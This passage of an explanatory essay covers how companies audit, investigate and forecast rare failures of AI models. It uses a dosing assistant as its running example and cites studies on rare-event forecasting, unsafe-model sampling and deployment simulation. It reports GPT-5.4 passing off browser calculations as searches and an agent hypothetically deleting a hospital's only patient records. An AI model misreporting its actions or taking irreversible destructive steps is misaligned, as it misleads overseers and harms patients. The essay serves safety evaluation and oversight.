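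Organisations can also lose what they have learned. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of several hospitals, notes that some wrote reports of poor outcomes on notepads and never formally registered them. It also cites evidence that estimates of harm from patient records depend strongly on how far reviewers agree. Reviewers can disagree about whether treatment caused the harm in a case, so a company should have more than one expert judge difficult cases.

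If each investigation takes a day, the assistant's 10 daily failures would keep 10 investigators busy, and near misses would add to the work. The company could group similar cases and investigate one from each group in depth. It should choose cases by the harm they could have done, so a tenfold overdose that a parent happened to notice deserves as much attention as one that put a child in hospital.

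### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

All the methods so far need failures to occur or someone to invent them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how close a model comes to failing on test questions that it usually answers safely.

Because a model's answers vary, researchers estimate for each question the probability *p* that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if *p* is tiny. They convert it to a score,

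*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

and take the 10 questions with the highest scores. For each of these, they calculate *S*, the approximate share of all questions that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values, suggests that at the top of many distributions ln *S* is close to a straight line when plotted against *ψ*. The researchers fit that line and extend it to questions too rare to appear in the test.

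Suppose the assistant's company tests 1,000 questions and finds the pattern in the first two rows of this table. Extending the line gives the last two rows.

| How rare the question is | Chance that one answer is dangerous | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 22,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 134 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 31 | Forecast |

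If this pattern holds for all the questions, asking each of the 1,000 test questions once has about a 0.6% chance of producing a dangerous answer. The chance rises to about 45% across 100,000 questions in real use. Nearly two-thirds of the expected failures come from questions rarer than 1 in 1,000, which the test may not contain.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of getting such instructions from any question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

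But the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of 10 were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. That is a serious weakness in a method meant to warn of catastrophes, although some of the error is unavoidable because the worst question in any batch depends partly on chance.

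The method can also require a lot of computation. Calculating the probability of one specific sentence is quick, but estimating how often a model gives any dangerous answer requires asking it each question many times. In one experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions, at least a million in total. They suggest reducing this work by dropping questions that are clearly not among the riskiest. They also suggest using the highest score in live traffic as a warning of how close a model is to failing.

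The straight line can be wrong if real users ask a rare kind of question that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. The result is promising, but a password game is much simpler than medical advice.

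Other researchers make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model and collects its answers to one question. Suppose the unsafe version fails once in 10 answers, and each failing answer is 1,000 times as likely to come from it as from the original. About 50 of 500 answers are then failures, and each counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the original is 50 / (500 × 1,000), or 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original would probably contain no failures. But if the unsafe version rarely fails in the same way as the original, the estimate can be much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

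Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one answer in 10 is somewhat bad, one in 10 of those is worse, and two further steps of the same size lead to a severe failure, the probability of the severe failure is 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used such stages to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 test runs. Eshra and colleagues generated their questions artificially, and warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to half-written answers, and spends more effort on those that seem to be heading towards failure.

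OpenAI uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) removed the last answer from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write another. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and the researchers later compared the forecasts based on these counts with the model's behaviour after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

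The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system. For 11 of the 20 behaviours, their forecast was better than assuming that the rate would not change, and it did better still for behaviours whose rate changed a lot.

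OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The assistant's dangerous answers are more common than that, so replaying 100,000 conversations could reveal about 10 if the grader recognised them. A grader that had learned the same wrong dose would miss these answers in both the forecast and the check after release, so the two figures would match.

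### Choosing a method

The methods help with different causes of misplaced confidence.

| Method | Nothing measures the failure | An average hides it | Nobody acts on a warning | People check less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Helps if auditors can recognise the failure | Helps if the sample is large enough | No | Helps by keeping people reading passed cases |
| Risk-weighted review | Helps if the risk score picks up the failure | Helps | No | No |
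| Overlap estimates | Helps if the monitors have different blind spots | No | No | No |
| Planted failures | Helps for the kinds planted | Helps if results are separate for each kind | Helps if the test includes the response | Helps by showing lapses and giving feedback |
| Charts for small groups | No | Helps for the groups chosen | No | No |
| Investigating cases | Helps once someone notices a case | Helps | Helps by tracing what happened to the warning | Helps by showing what people did not check |
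| Forecasting | Helps if a test can score the failure | Helps | No | No |

Of the methods in the table, only planted failures can test the response to a failure before anyone gets hurt. A company could plant a dangerous conversation at three in the morning and measure how long the pharmacist on duty takes to read it and follow the escalation rule.

Even the best detection comes too late for some failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that AI agents now run code, manage files and use outside services for long periods without sustained human oversight. If an agent permanently deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, an audit the next morning can explain the loss but cannot undo it. The hospital has to block the deletion until a person approves it, or keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. Similarly, software has to compare the assistant's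 recommended dose with a table of safe limits before the parent sees the answer. These safety checks can also miss failures or block harmless actions. The company can plant unsafe doses in a test copy of the assistant to measure how often the dose check catches them.
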